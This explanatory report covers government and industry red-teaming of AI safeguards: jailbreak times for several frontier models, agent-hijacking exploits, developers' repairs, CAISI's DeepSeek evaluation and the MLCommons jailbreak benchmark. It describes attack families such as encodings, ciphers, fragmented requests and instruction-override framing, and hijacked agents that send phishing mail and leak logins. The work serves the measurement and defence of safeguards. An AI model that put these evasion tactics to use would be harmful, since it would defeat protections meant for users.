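The R² was 0.097, meaning that a straight-line relationship with capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. The correlation was about 0.31, so Davies describes more capable models as a bit more robust. That difference is small compared with the 40-fold gap between the two systems above. The relationship was also weak in Gray Swan's later competition on agent hijacking.

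These data record how often existing attacks worked, not how long a new one took to find. The models also came from companies that put different amounts of work into their safeguards, so the data can't show what would happen if one company made its model more capable and changed nothing else. UK AISI thinks such a model could even become easier to attack, for instance if it understood messages that a weaker monitoring model could not.

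A new model that does well on other tests may still have weak safeguards, so each new model needs its own safeguard test. UK AISI attributes differences in safeguard strength mainly to how much effort and money companies put into building, testing and deploying defences. If a company improves a model's knowledge of biology but leaves its safeguards as they were, a successful jailbreak becomes more dangerous without becoming much harder to find.

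### The results from 2026

UK AISI's published results in 2026 mostly concern cyber misuse, and they appear in the developers' system cards.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a universal jailbreak that took six hours of expert work to develop. It produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem in the version it provided prevented UK AISI from checking whether the final configuration worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the safeguards before those updates, not to the product OpenAI released.

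UK AISI tested the final launch version of Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the testers needed a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got answers to single questions in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row, but they couldn't reliably make it complete long tasks. They were still improving the attack when Anthropic released the model, which was later withdrawn.

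The results for GPT-5.6 followed in July. In each of several rounds of testing and repair with OpenAI, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks, and they appeared to preserve its abilities. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific attacks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

| System | Type of misuse | Time | What the jailbreak achieved |
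|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier unnamed system, 2024–25 | Biological | About 10 minutes | High compliance, using a public attack |
| Later unnamed system, 2024–25 | Biological | Over 7 hours | High compliance, using a new attack |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours | Prohibited content for all queries supplied, including agent tasks |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Cyber | A few hours | Answers to single questions |
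| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Cyber | About 2 more days | Several steps of agent tasks, but not whole long tasks reliably |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours, in every round | Completion of long agent tasks |

Developers' claims about later models use other measures. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal rate does not show how many hours a jailbreak would take, because an attacker may need only one technique that works. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1, which is a narrower claim than finding no universal jailbreak. UK AISI also published a test of Astra in September, but it concerned unauthorised attacks by the model in simulations. The red team's other posts between July and late November covered monitoring systems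 and cheating by models during tests, and none reported a new jailbreak time.

### One set of safeguards, many attackers

Anthropic also asked other people to attack Fable 5's cyber safeguards, or very similar ones fitted to Claude Opus 4.8. By 5 June, participants in a public bounty programme had made about 100,000 attempts on the Opus version, which Anthropic estimates took on the order of 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and succeeded on only two individual tasks. A separate partner tested Fable 5 itself with 30 public jailbreaks, and the model complied with no harmful requests. UK AISI, however, obtained answers to harmful questions within a few hours.

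The difference is smaller than it first appears, because a thousand hours in the bounty programme are not equivalent to a thousand hours of work by UK AISI's experts. Participants in the programme had to get the model to complete a task, while UK AISI's early success involved only single questions. The participants also had no access to the interface that programs use to send requests, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after the safeguards blocked them.

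Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Specialists got answers to single questions sooner than that, but after more than two days they still could not get the model to complete long tasks reliably. The developer and the tester therefore need to agree in advance on what counts as a successful jailbreak, or each can cite whichever time suits its case.

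### Why a shorter time can mislead

The drop in the table from more than seven hours for the later unnamed system to six hours for GPT-5.5 and a few hours for Fable 5 does not show that safeguards are getting weaker. The first test concerned biological misuse and the other two concerned cyberattacks, and the time for Fable 5 is for an easier goal than the time for GPT-5.5. UK AISI warns that its times for Fable 5 are not a measure of relative robustness and are not directly comparable with its other tests.

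Attackers also improve with practice. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have made progress. OpenAI finds that outside red teams build up knowledge from one launch to the next. In February 2026, UK AISI automated part of its search for universal jailbreaks. If the testers break a new model in half the time they needed for the old one, it may be because they have become more than twice as fast.

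Testing time can also overstate the strength of safeguards. UK AISI had to adapt its methods substantially to test Fable 5 on long agent tasks, so some of those two days probably went into preparing a new kind of test. A team that had already done this work might have been faster against the same safeguards.

Published times also measure different things. "Six hours of expert red-teaming" is an amount of work, while "within a few hours of access" is a period in which several people may have worked at once. Neither phrase shows how much computing time the testers used, which matters more as the search for jailbreaks becomes automated. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of processor time in its own search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. A useful report would give the number of testers, their hours of work, their computing budget and the access they had.

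### Old and new attacks on old and new models

Testers can separate the effect of better attacks from that of weaker safeguards by trying both old and new methods on both old and new models, which gives four results. The table shows three ways these might turn out, with invented numbers for the hours needed to find a universal jailbreak. The type of misuse, the access and the definition of success are the same throughout.

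| Test | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 methods on the 2025 model | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 2025 methods on the 2026 model | 24 hours | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| 2026 methods on the 2025 model | 1 hour | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 2026 methods on the 2026 model | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |

An institute that tests each new model with its latest methods sees only the top and bottom rows. In all three cases, the time falls from 8 hours to 4, so the safeguards appear to have become half as strong.

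In case A, that conclusion is wrong. The 2026 model's safeguards are better: they last three times as long as its predecessor's against the 2025 methods and four times as long against the 2026 methods. But the 2026 methods are eight times as fast as the 2025 methods on the old model and six times as fast on the new one. The headline time has fallen because the attackers have improved more than the defenders, so users of the new model are easier targets in 2026 than users of the old model were in 2025.

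In case B, the safeguards really are weaker. Testers break the new model in half the time they need for the old one, whichever methods they use, and the new methods are no faster than the old ones. The developer should look for something it removed or changed between the two versions.

Case C has no single answer. The new model resists the old methods much better than the old model does, but it resists the new methods less well. On the old model, the new methods work no better than the old ones. Perhaps the developer trained the new model against known attacks and introduced a different weakness. An average would hide this, so the testers need to publish all four results and investigate the new weakness.

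The hardest cell to fill is the one that tests 2025 methods against the 2026 model, because testers can't forget what they have learned since. They can save their finished attacks and rerun them unchanged, measuring the share of prohibited requests that the model answers. OpenAI did something similar with the universal jailbreak from its automated search. The attack succeeded on 10% of CyberGym tasks at first and on none after the company strengthened its safeguards. The repair worked against this attack, but a small change to the attack might make it effective again.

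An automated attacker is a better substitute if testers use the same unchanged copy each time, since it can adapt to each model without gaining experience between tests. Anthropic used one such attacker on several models, allowing it up to 400 turns per task and letting it go back or start again when the safeguards blocked it. The attacker got Claude Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short cyber tasks, Opus 4.8 57%, and Fable 5 5%. Anthropic chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect refusals or blocks rather than a lack of skill.

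This is good evidence that Fable 5 resisted that attacker better than the older models did. But Anthropic developed the attacker as part of its work on the classifiers, so the attacker's low success rate may partly reflect this preparation. The experiment also compares models under one set of methods, so it can't show how much attackers have improved. To measure that, Anthropic would have to run a newer attacker on the older models as well.

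Testers should repeat each of the four searches, because one team may find a jailbreak early by luck. If the time to find a jailbreak with the same model and methods varies between 3 and 9 hours, a fall from 8 hours to 4 is weak evidence of any change. Testers also need the old system in its original form, including its classifiers and standing instructions. A developer that has since updated those safeguards would have to keep a copy of the earlier version and let the testers use it.

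## What developers did with government findings in 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described what CAISI and UK AISI had found in its systems and what it had changed in response. All of this work was voluntary. CAISI's part began with agreements in 2024 that gave it access to both companies' new models before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024).

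### ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, carries out tasks for a user on websites and other computer systems. OpenAI reports in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that CAISI's staff used early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released product. They found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

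CAISI at first thought the product's other protections would stop attackers from using the two flaws. Its staff then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, which bypassed the protections that relied on AI. The full attack worked about half the time. An ordinary security review might have dismissed the flaws as harmless, and a benchmark like AgentDojo checks only whether an agent follows planted instructions, so neither would have revealed the danger by itself.

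CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. OpenAI does not explain what it changed or mention a retest by CAISI, so the speed of the fix is only weak evidence that it held.

The work with UK AISI did include repeated testing. It began in May 2025, continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and concerned biological misuse. UK AISI attacked prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again, with meetings roughly every week. The testers could use versions of the models with some safeguards removed, and OpenAI switched off individual protections so that they could test the others separately. They filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to others by retraining its classifiers. OpenAI does not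 say how long these fixes took.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the full set of safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal jailbreak then took sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings in the monitoring system. Like the hours of work that UK AISI counts, these warnings add to the difficulty of an attack, because OpenAI can ban an account that triggers too many. But OpenAI had switched off bans for the testers, so the exercise could not measure how soon a real attacker would lose an account, or how much spreading the work over several accounts would help.

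### Claude's classifiers

Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which it uses to detect and block jailbreaks. The testers examined them on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. As Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains, they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong protection. They also had documents on the design of the safeguards, a list of known weaknesses and the detailed rules on prohibited content.

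The testers could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked. A tester who makes a small change to a message and sees its score fall from 0.98 to 0.71 knows that the change helped, even though the classifier still blocks the message.

Anthropic describes five kinds of finding:

| What the testers found | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| False annotations could make early classifiers miss an attack | Patched the weakness |
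| A universal jailbreak encoded harmful conversations so that the usual detection methods missed them | Restructured the safeguards |
| Ciphers and similar disguises hid harmful requests | Improved detection of disguised content |
| Harmful text got through in harmless-looking fragments | Improved the filters for these cases |
| An automated system turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was still using the result to improve the safeguards |

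A patch is a reasonable response to a narrow weakness, but Anthropic restructured its safeguards after the second finding because it judged that blocking one jailbreak would leave the underlying weakness in place. For example, if a filter recognises harmful requests in English and a tester gets past it in Welsh, the developer can train the filter on Welsh, which stops that attack. It can instead translate every message before the filter reads it, which may also stop attacks in languages that nobody has tried yet.

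Anthropic does not report the number of findings, how long repairs took, or the success rates before and after the changes. It also claims that the improved classifiers can recognise disguised content "regardless of encoding method", which no test could establish because nobody can try every possible disguise.

### Four kinds of repair

A developer can *retrain the model* to resist an attack, and the improvement carries over to every product that uses the new version. Digital Watch's *Atlas agent mode fortifies OpenAI's ChatGPT security* reports that OpenAI did this for the agent in its Atlas browser and also strengthened its safeguards. The attacks used in training came from OpenAI's own automated red teaming. However, retraining can change unrelated behaviour, and it usually makes an attack less likely to work without ruling it out. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Outlook on AI Browser Security Is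 Bleak* reports that OpenAI expects nobody will ever completely solve the problem of planted instructions.

*Retraining a safety classifier* is usually quicker, since the classifier is smaller and the model doesn't have to change. Governments can contribute both attacks and expert knowledge to this work. Anthropic developed a classifier for nuclear misuse with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and runs it on conversations with Claude.

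But a classifier can block only what passes through it, and UK AISI found settings in OpenAI's products that let harmful material enter or leave unchecked. Better training would not have helped, so OpenAI changed the settings. VentureBeat reports that FAR.AI, a research organisation that also tested ChatGPT Agent, found only three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours, but thought the product relied so heavily on monitoring that the monitor could be a single point of failure.

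Restricting an agent's tools or permissions limits the damage from an attack that succeeds. An agent that can draft emails but not send them can't email a stolen file to anyone, even if an attacker has deceived it. But it also can't send the emails its user wants to send. Developers often compromise by asking the user to approve risky actions, but a user who sees fifty such requests a day may stop reading them.

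*Changing the system's design* can remove a whole class of weaknesses, as Anthropic tried to do when it restructured its safeguards. This approach tends to take the most work, and the new design may have weaknesses of its own. Earlier test results are also weak evidence about the redesigned system, so testers have to start again. A developer facing a serious attack may therefore retrain a classifier or withdraw a permission first, to protect users while it works on a better design.

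### Regression testing

After any of these repairs, the developer needs to use *regression testing* to see what else has changed. This means rerunning earlier tests to confirm that the system still passes them. For a safeguard, it should cover old attacks, variants of the new attack and harmless requests.

Old attacks can start working again because safeguards depend on one another, as the housing agency found when its engineers rewrote the assistant's instructions. OpenAI kept the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found against its monitoring system and tested later versions against each of them.

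Developers also need to keep old tests after adding harder ones. In its safety document for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI reported results on an older set of requests and on a harder set that resembled real conversations. The agent did about as well as the earlier model o3 on the older set. OpenAI planned to stop publishing results for that set, which is reasonable if nearly every model does well on it. The set would still be worth running privately, because a sudden drop in the score would show that a change had damaged something.

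Testers can try variants of the new attack to check whether the developer has fixed the weakness or only taught the system to recognise one text. They might keep the attacker's goal but change the wording, the user's task or where the agent reads the planted instruction. CAISI found that some families of attacks in Gray Swan's competition worked across many scenarios and models, so a fix that stops an attack in one setting may fail in another.

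A retest also needs enough attempts. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time, so one failed attempt after the repair would be almost no evidence that the repair worked. Five failures in a row would be good evidence of some improvement, since an unchanged system would produce them only about 3% of the time (0.5^5). But an attack that worked 5% of the time would still fail five times in a row 77% of the time. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 5%, the tester needs 59 independent attempts without a success, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05.

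Testing a repaired system with harmless requests shows whether the repair has made it less useful. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports an extreme case in agents that control robots. When DeepSeek-V3.2 planned the robot's actions, the RoboSafe safeguard blocked about 75% of safe instructions. The agent completed 21% of its safe tasks with RoboSafe, compared with 62% without any safeguard.

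Much smaller error rates also matter in a popular product. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them malicious. Retraining its classifier increases the number of malicious requests it catches from 90 to 99, but also increases the share of harmless requests it blocks from 0.1% to 0.5%. The service then stops nine more malicious requests a day and blocks about 4,000 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if the nine requests concern biological weapons, but it is hard to justify for something as minor as rude poems.

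### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, releases open-weight models, so CAISI could test them without the company's cooperation. CAISI published its evaluation on 30 September 2025, less than three weeks after the accounts by OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks, some public and some private, also covered capability and political censorship.

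CAISI tested hijacking by running the models as agents in a simulated environment. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those based on leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives the rates for one hijacking task and a range for jailbreaks.

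| Test | DeepSeek | American models | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent tries to send out two-factor login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% | Ticong |
| Model answers overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% | NIST |
| Model gives detailed harmful answers under public jailbreaks | 95–100% | 5–12% | Ticong |

*FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) records a jailbreak success rate of 39.6% for the same model, R1-0528, on 96 prompts, much lower than CAISI's 94%. The tests used different requests and jailbreaks, so the two figures don't contradict each other. The gap between 94% and 8% within CAISI's test is therefore more informative than the 94% alone.

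The model's version and the type of attack matter just as much. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), jailbreaks succeeded 9.6% of the time on DeepSeek-V3.2 and 45.3% on a variant, V3.2-Speciale. In *Beyond Direct Access* (2026), attacks that exploit the way agents use resources succeeded 89.6% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 84.1% against DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the American model had no advantage. CAISI's 2025 results are good evidence about three models and the attacks it tried on them, but they don't establish that Chinese models in general are easier to hijack.

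#### Criticism of the evaluation

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who makes models without the usual refusals, calls CAISI's evaluation a political attack on open research. He objects that outsiders cannot check CAISI's private benchmarks. He also complains that CAISI left out other open models such as Meta's Llama, when including them might have shown that weak safeguards are common to open models rather than specific to DeepSeek.

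The criticism of private benchmarks has some merit, although publishing them would let developers train their models on the test questions. The complaint about missing comparisons with open-weight models is only partly right, because gpt-oss, one of the American models compared, is open-weight. But one such model is a small sample, and an average over all the American models doesn't show how gpt-oss performed.

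The evaluation also had a political purpose. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". That conclusion goes well beyond what the hijacking and jailbreak tests showed, because a business using DeepSeek can add its own protections. Hartford accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak and advises anyone building a product to test the model and filter both requests and answers.

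### Later evaluations of open-weight models

CAISI's next published evaluations of Chinese open-weight models focused on capability. In November 2025, it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it only modestly more capable than DeepSeek V3.1. In April 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. Neither evaluation included hijacking or jailbreak rates, so a business choosing a model for its security would have learned little from them.

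In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) again examined security, comparing the model with American models and with other Chinese ones, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. Z.ai, another Chinese company, had released GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

CAISI ran the hijacking tests on its private benchmark, HijackEval, which gives an agent simulated email, calendar entries and documents. It tried 31 public attacks on each model in practice scenarios, chose the best for each attacker's goal and entry point, and tested those in separate scenarios. None of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated attacker that developed new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. Because this second test covered only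 one goal and one entry point, CAISI describes the model as only "potentially more robust" than its Chinese rivals.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that required it to develop ways of exploiting software flaws. CAISI suggests that the model's safeguards are less effective when a dangerous task has no openly malicious purpose. On sensitive biological questions, GLM-5.2 complied more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese ones.

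CAISI tested the American models with their developers' classifiers and the Chinese models without added safeguards. A person who downloads a Chinese model and runs it unaltered gets the same setup, but the test compares complete products with bare models. GLM-5.2 might do better if a company added its own classifier. But someone intent on misuse could remove the model's trained refusals, so CAISI treats its jailbreak results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model.

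### Why a warning does not repair existing copies

OpenAI could fix ChatGPT Agent for every user within a day because the product runs on computers it controls. DeepSeek cannot change copies of R1-0528 on other people's computers. It can publish a better version, but each operator must then learn about it, download it, check that it works with their other software and switch over. NIST reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, so many people already had copies when a warning came in September.

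Honest users have good reason to act on a warning about hijacking, since they would be the victims. They can install a safer version, remove some of the agent's tools or choose another model. A warning about jailbreaks has much less effect on people who want a model's help with a crime. They have no reason to switch to a version with stronger safeguards, and may use the published results to choose the one with the weakest.

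The best time to fix an open-weight model is before its developer releases the parameters. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the parameters by 27 July. On 23 July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a company network. Moonshot then had four days before the planned release date, which is very little time to retrain a model and test it again. Even if it had several months, stronger refusals would help only until someone removed them from a downloaded copy. A developer worried about misuse would therefore have to limit what the model can do or keep the parameters private.

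### Who decides what the public learns

Critics of voluntary testing can argue that it lets companies choose what governments test and what the public hears about it. The accounts from 2025 partly support this criticism. Neither NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) nor UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* contains any figures. Both refer readers to the companies' posts for details. OpenAI disclosed a repair that took one business day but gave no repair times for the problems UK AISI reported, and Anthropic gave no repair times at all. A company could also refuse access to a product it expected to do badly. The accounts contain no evidence that either company did so, but readers would be unlikely to find out if one had.

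Supporters reply that testers would find less without the companies' help. An outsider could not have attacked prototype safeguards, watched the classifiers' scores or read the monitoring models' reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that this access let UK AISI find failures that would have been much harder for malicious users to reach, and UK AISI also credits its access. Because the testers worked on prototypes, the companies could fix some weaknesses before users were exposed to them. Companies also sometimes publish unflattering findings voluntarily. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI disclosed that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing.

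In its evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI chose the models and tests itself and published comparative rates that were unfavorable to the developer. But it had no access to prototypes, and NIST's announcement does not mention any fixes by DeepSeek. CAISI's independence from the developer also did not make it neutral, since its mandate includes advancing American leadership in AI.

Voluntary agreements could address part of the objection by requiring testers to publish the number and severity of their findings, the time each repair took and the result of a retest. Testers could publish this without revealing how any attack worked. OpenAI has already published all of this for the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, except the result of a retest.

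## Updating a shared jailbreak benchmark

CAISI and UK AISI can change their own tests whenever they like. A benchmark shared by many organisations is harder to revise, because developers and buyers want to compare new scores with old ones. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and researchers, faced this problem when it extended its AILuminate safety tests to jailbreaks in October 2025.

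Volunteers in open working groups design MLCommons' benchmarks. The organization's main government partner on this work is Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, a testing body it owns, helped develop AILuminate, and the foundation is leading work on a Chinese-language version. Researchers from NASA and the US national laboratories at Argonne and Berkeley co-authored the jailbreak benchmark. *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists government bodies among those that MLCommons' benchmarks support. But the published jailbreak results are anonymous, so no agency could use them to choose between products.

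### How version 0.5 works

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes version 0.5 of the benchmark, which MLCommons calls a draft. The main test starts with 1,200 written requests in 12 categories of harm, including violent crime, hate, privacy, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. The testers first send the unaltered requests to a system and record the share of safe answers. A program then rewrites every request with every attack in the set, and the testers send those versions too.

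The attacks either surround the request with misleading text, such as a fictional scenario, or disguise its wording, for instance by encoding or translating it. Version 0.5 leaves out a third class, in which a computer searches for text that gets a model to comply. All the attacks were publicly known, but MLCommons does not say which ones it used. It numbers them up to 19, and if that is the total, each system received 22,800 attack prompts.

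A language model labels each answer safe or unsafe. The *resilience gap* is the share of safe answers without attack minus the share under attack. In an example from MLCommons, a system gives 80% safe answers normally and 60% under attack, so its gap is 20 percentage points. With the prompt counts above, that would mean 960 safe answers to 1,200 plain requests and 13,680 to 22,800 attack prompts.

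The testers ran 39 open-weight models from the top 100 in a public ranking. They wanted to test as many as possible quickly, so they skipped any that failed to run. The averages therefore come from a convenience sample that excludes closed models such as Claude and GPT-5.

| Category | Safe without attack | Safe under attack | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 88.9% | 63.2% | 25.7 points |
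| Indiscriminate weapons | 79.9% | 56.4% | 23.5 points |
| Violent crimes | 75.2% | 55.9% | 19.3 points |
| Sexual content | 59.3% | 52.9% | 6.4 points |
| All 12 categories | 79.9% | 60.1% | 19.8 points |

All 39 systems gave a smaller share of safe answers under attack, and 35 fell by at least one grade on a five-level scale from Poor to Excellent. In a smaller test of five models that accept pictures as well as text, that share fell by an average of 25.3 points.

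The grades compare each system with a reference model. A system is Good if it gives unsafe answers 0.5 to 1.5 times as often as the reference. The grade boundaries on MLCommons' results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, imply that the reference gave unsafe answers about 15.4% of the time. So a Good system could give unsafe answers to as many as 23% of requests, which few buyers would guess from the grade.

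### Why a small gap can be bad news

Sexual content has by far the smallest gap in the table, but also the smallest share of safe answers under attack. Even without attacks, the models gave unsafe answers to about 41% of these requests, so the attacks had fewer safe answers to turn unsafe. Hate has the largest gap, although the models still gave a larger share of safe answers under attack in that category than for sexual content.

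The same thing can happen with whole systems. In an invented example, system A gives 95% safe answers normally and 75% under attack, while system B gives 55% and 50%. A's gap is 20 points and B's is only 5, but B gives unsafe answers twice as often under attack. Dividing the score under attack by the normal score also makes B look better, at 91% to A's 79%. MLCommons publishes both scores with the gap, and a buyer who cares about misuse should look first at the score under attack.

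A system that refused every request would score 100% on both tests and have no gap. Scale AI's *Fortress*, another safeguard benchmark, checks for this over-refusal by pairing each malicious request with a harmless one and reporting how often the model refuses the harmless requests.

### Errors by the automated judge

There are too many answers to read by hand, so the results depend on the judge. Goel and colleagues compared five candidate judges on 921 labelled examples, which they had rewritten with the attacks. The judge they chose labelled 17.1% of unsafe answers as safe and 29.7% of safe answers as unsafe. They consider it too inaccurate for a finished benchmark but stable enough to tell better systems from worse ones.

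These errors can distort the gap. If a share *s* of the answers is actually safe, the judge will rate a share of 0.703*s* + 0.171(1 − *s*) as safe. A perfectly safe system would score only 70.3%. By this formula, the average score of 60.1% under attack would mean that about 81% of the answers were actually safe, slightly more than the score without attacks.

The attacks may still have had an effect. The score without attacks also contains errors, and the true share of safe answers there may be well above 79.9%. The 921 examples may also differ from the answers the 39 models gave. But an average of 79.9% is impossible under the formula, so the judge must make different errors on plain requests, probably fewer false alarms. Some of the 19.8-point gap may therefore come from the judge rather than the models. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presents using one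 judge for both tests as a way to isolate the effect of the attacks, but this works only if the judge is equally accurate in both.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) lists judges biased towards particular models and attacks among the common faults of safety tests, along with a lack of manual checks. Goel and colleagues suggest that testers keep a changing set of difficult answers and require the judge to perform well on it before each release. They also suggest using a judge from a different developer than the system under test, so that the two are less likely to share blind spots.

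### What version 0.7 changed

Version 0.7, released in February 2026, contains no scores. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain that they had not measured the judge's reliability separately for each kind of attack, so new results might have misled readers. They revised the method instead.

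Their main change is a taxonomy that sorts attacks by mechanism, meaning how the prompt manipulates the model. Version 0.5 had grouped attacks under looser labels. Informal collections also tend to contain too many famous attacks, such as role-play, and too few of the less familiar kinds. When the mix changes, nobody can tell whether a system has improved or the test has become easier. The new taxonomy has four families:

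- *Perturbation* changes the spelling or wording of a request but keeps its meaning.
- *Encoding abuse* changes how the text is represented or formatted.
- *Overt carriers* place the request in an open frame, such as a role or an instruction to ignore the rules.
- *Composition and ordering* assembles the prompt from parts, or arranges them, in a way that gets past the safeguards.

Each attack belongs in exactly one of the narrower categories below these families, so two laboratories should label the same prompt the same way. Testers can then report results by mechanism. Suppose a system gives safe answers to 80% of perturbation attacks and 40% of encoding-abuse attacks. It scores 60% on a test with equal numbers of each. If the next edition has 30% perturbation and 70% encoding abuse, the system's score falls to 52% even though the system hasn't changed. Separate scores for the two families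 would show that the drop came from the new mix of attacks.

Version 0.7 also calls for attack code that another laboratory can use to generate the same attacks from the same requests. The code should apply documented changes with recorded settings, and people should check its output. MLCommons plans to review the taxonomy periodically as new strategies appear, while keeping its structure stable.

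The new method excludes cross-language attacks, which version 0.5 included. Those attacks contributed to the old scores, so a higher score on a benchmark built on the new method might only reflect their omission.

MLCommons had planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, with a more accurate judge, more languages and named systems. In June, it still listed the 0.5 draft as its jailbreak benchmark.

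### Selecting and retiring attacks

To find attacks, Maple and colleagues searched academic databases and practitioners' collections for material from 2015 to 2025, using criteria they had set in advance. A source had to explain its attack in enough detail to classify. They gave priority to attacks with reproducible material and measured results against safety-trained models, and excluded attacks that don't work on modern models.

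A literature search can miss an attack that is spreading quickly online. Maple and colleagues therefore let MLCommons' security group add such an attack to the sample by consensus if, for example, it has received substantial press coverage or appears in vendors' warnings. They record these attacks separately from the rest of the sample. The method also sorts attack mechanisms into three tiers, and only the first counts towards published results. MLCommons could use the other two to study a new attack before it affects any scores.

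Retiring an attack also changes scores. Goel and colleagues found that two attacks had a large effect on the 39 models and the weakest had almost none. Because each attack has equal weight, the weak ones lower the average effect. Suppose two of ten attacks reduce a system's share of safe answers by 60 points and the other eight reduce it by 10. The resilience gap is 20 points. If the testers retire four of the weak attacks, the gap rises to 26.7 points even if the system hasn't changed, and the developer may be blamed for a decline.

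Testers can reasonably retire an attack from the main score once it has failed against nearly every current system for several editions, but they should keep it for regression testing. Sometimes a whole test reaches this point. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a fixed set of 1,000 human-written prompts, has been labeled "deprecated" since January 2025.

### Linking scores from two editions

Adding new attacks keeps a benchmark relevant but makes new scores hard to compare with earlier ones. The standard remedy is to run the old and new editions on the same systems at about the same time, then use the results to convert scores from one scale to the other. The table gives invented figures for the share of safe answers from four systems under attack.

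| System | Old edition | New edition |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 78% |
| B | 80% | 66% |
| C | 70% | 54% |
| D | 60% | 42% |

The new edition is harder for every system, especially the weaker ones. The results fit a straight line in which the new score equals 1.2 times the old score, minus 30.

Suppose a developer's previous model scored 80% on the old edition and its latest model scores 72% on the new one. Despite the lower score, the safeguards have probably improved by about 5 points on the old scale, because 72% on the new edition corresponds to (72 + 30) ÷ 1.2 = 85% on the old one.

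Real results would scatter around the line, so testers need many more than four systems and should publish a margin of error. The systems must also stay the same while both tests run. Open-weight models work well for this because a saved copy doesn't change. But the best closed models may score higher than any open-weight model in the comparison, and the line is much less reliable outside the range of scores used to fit it.

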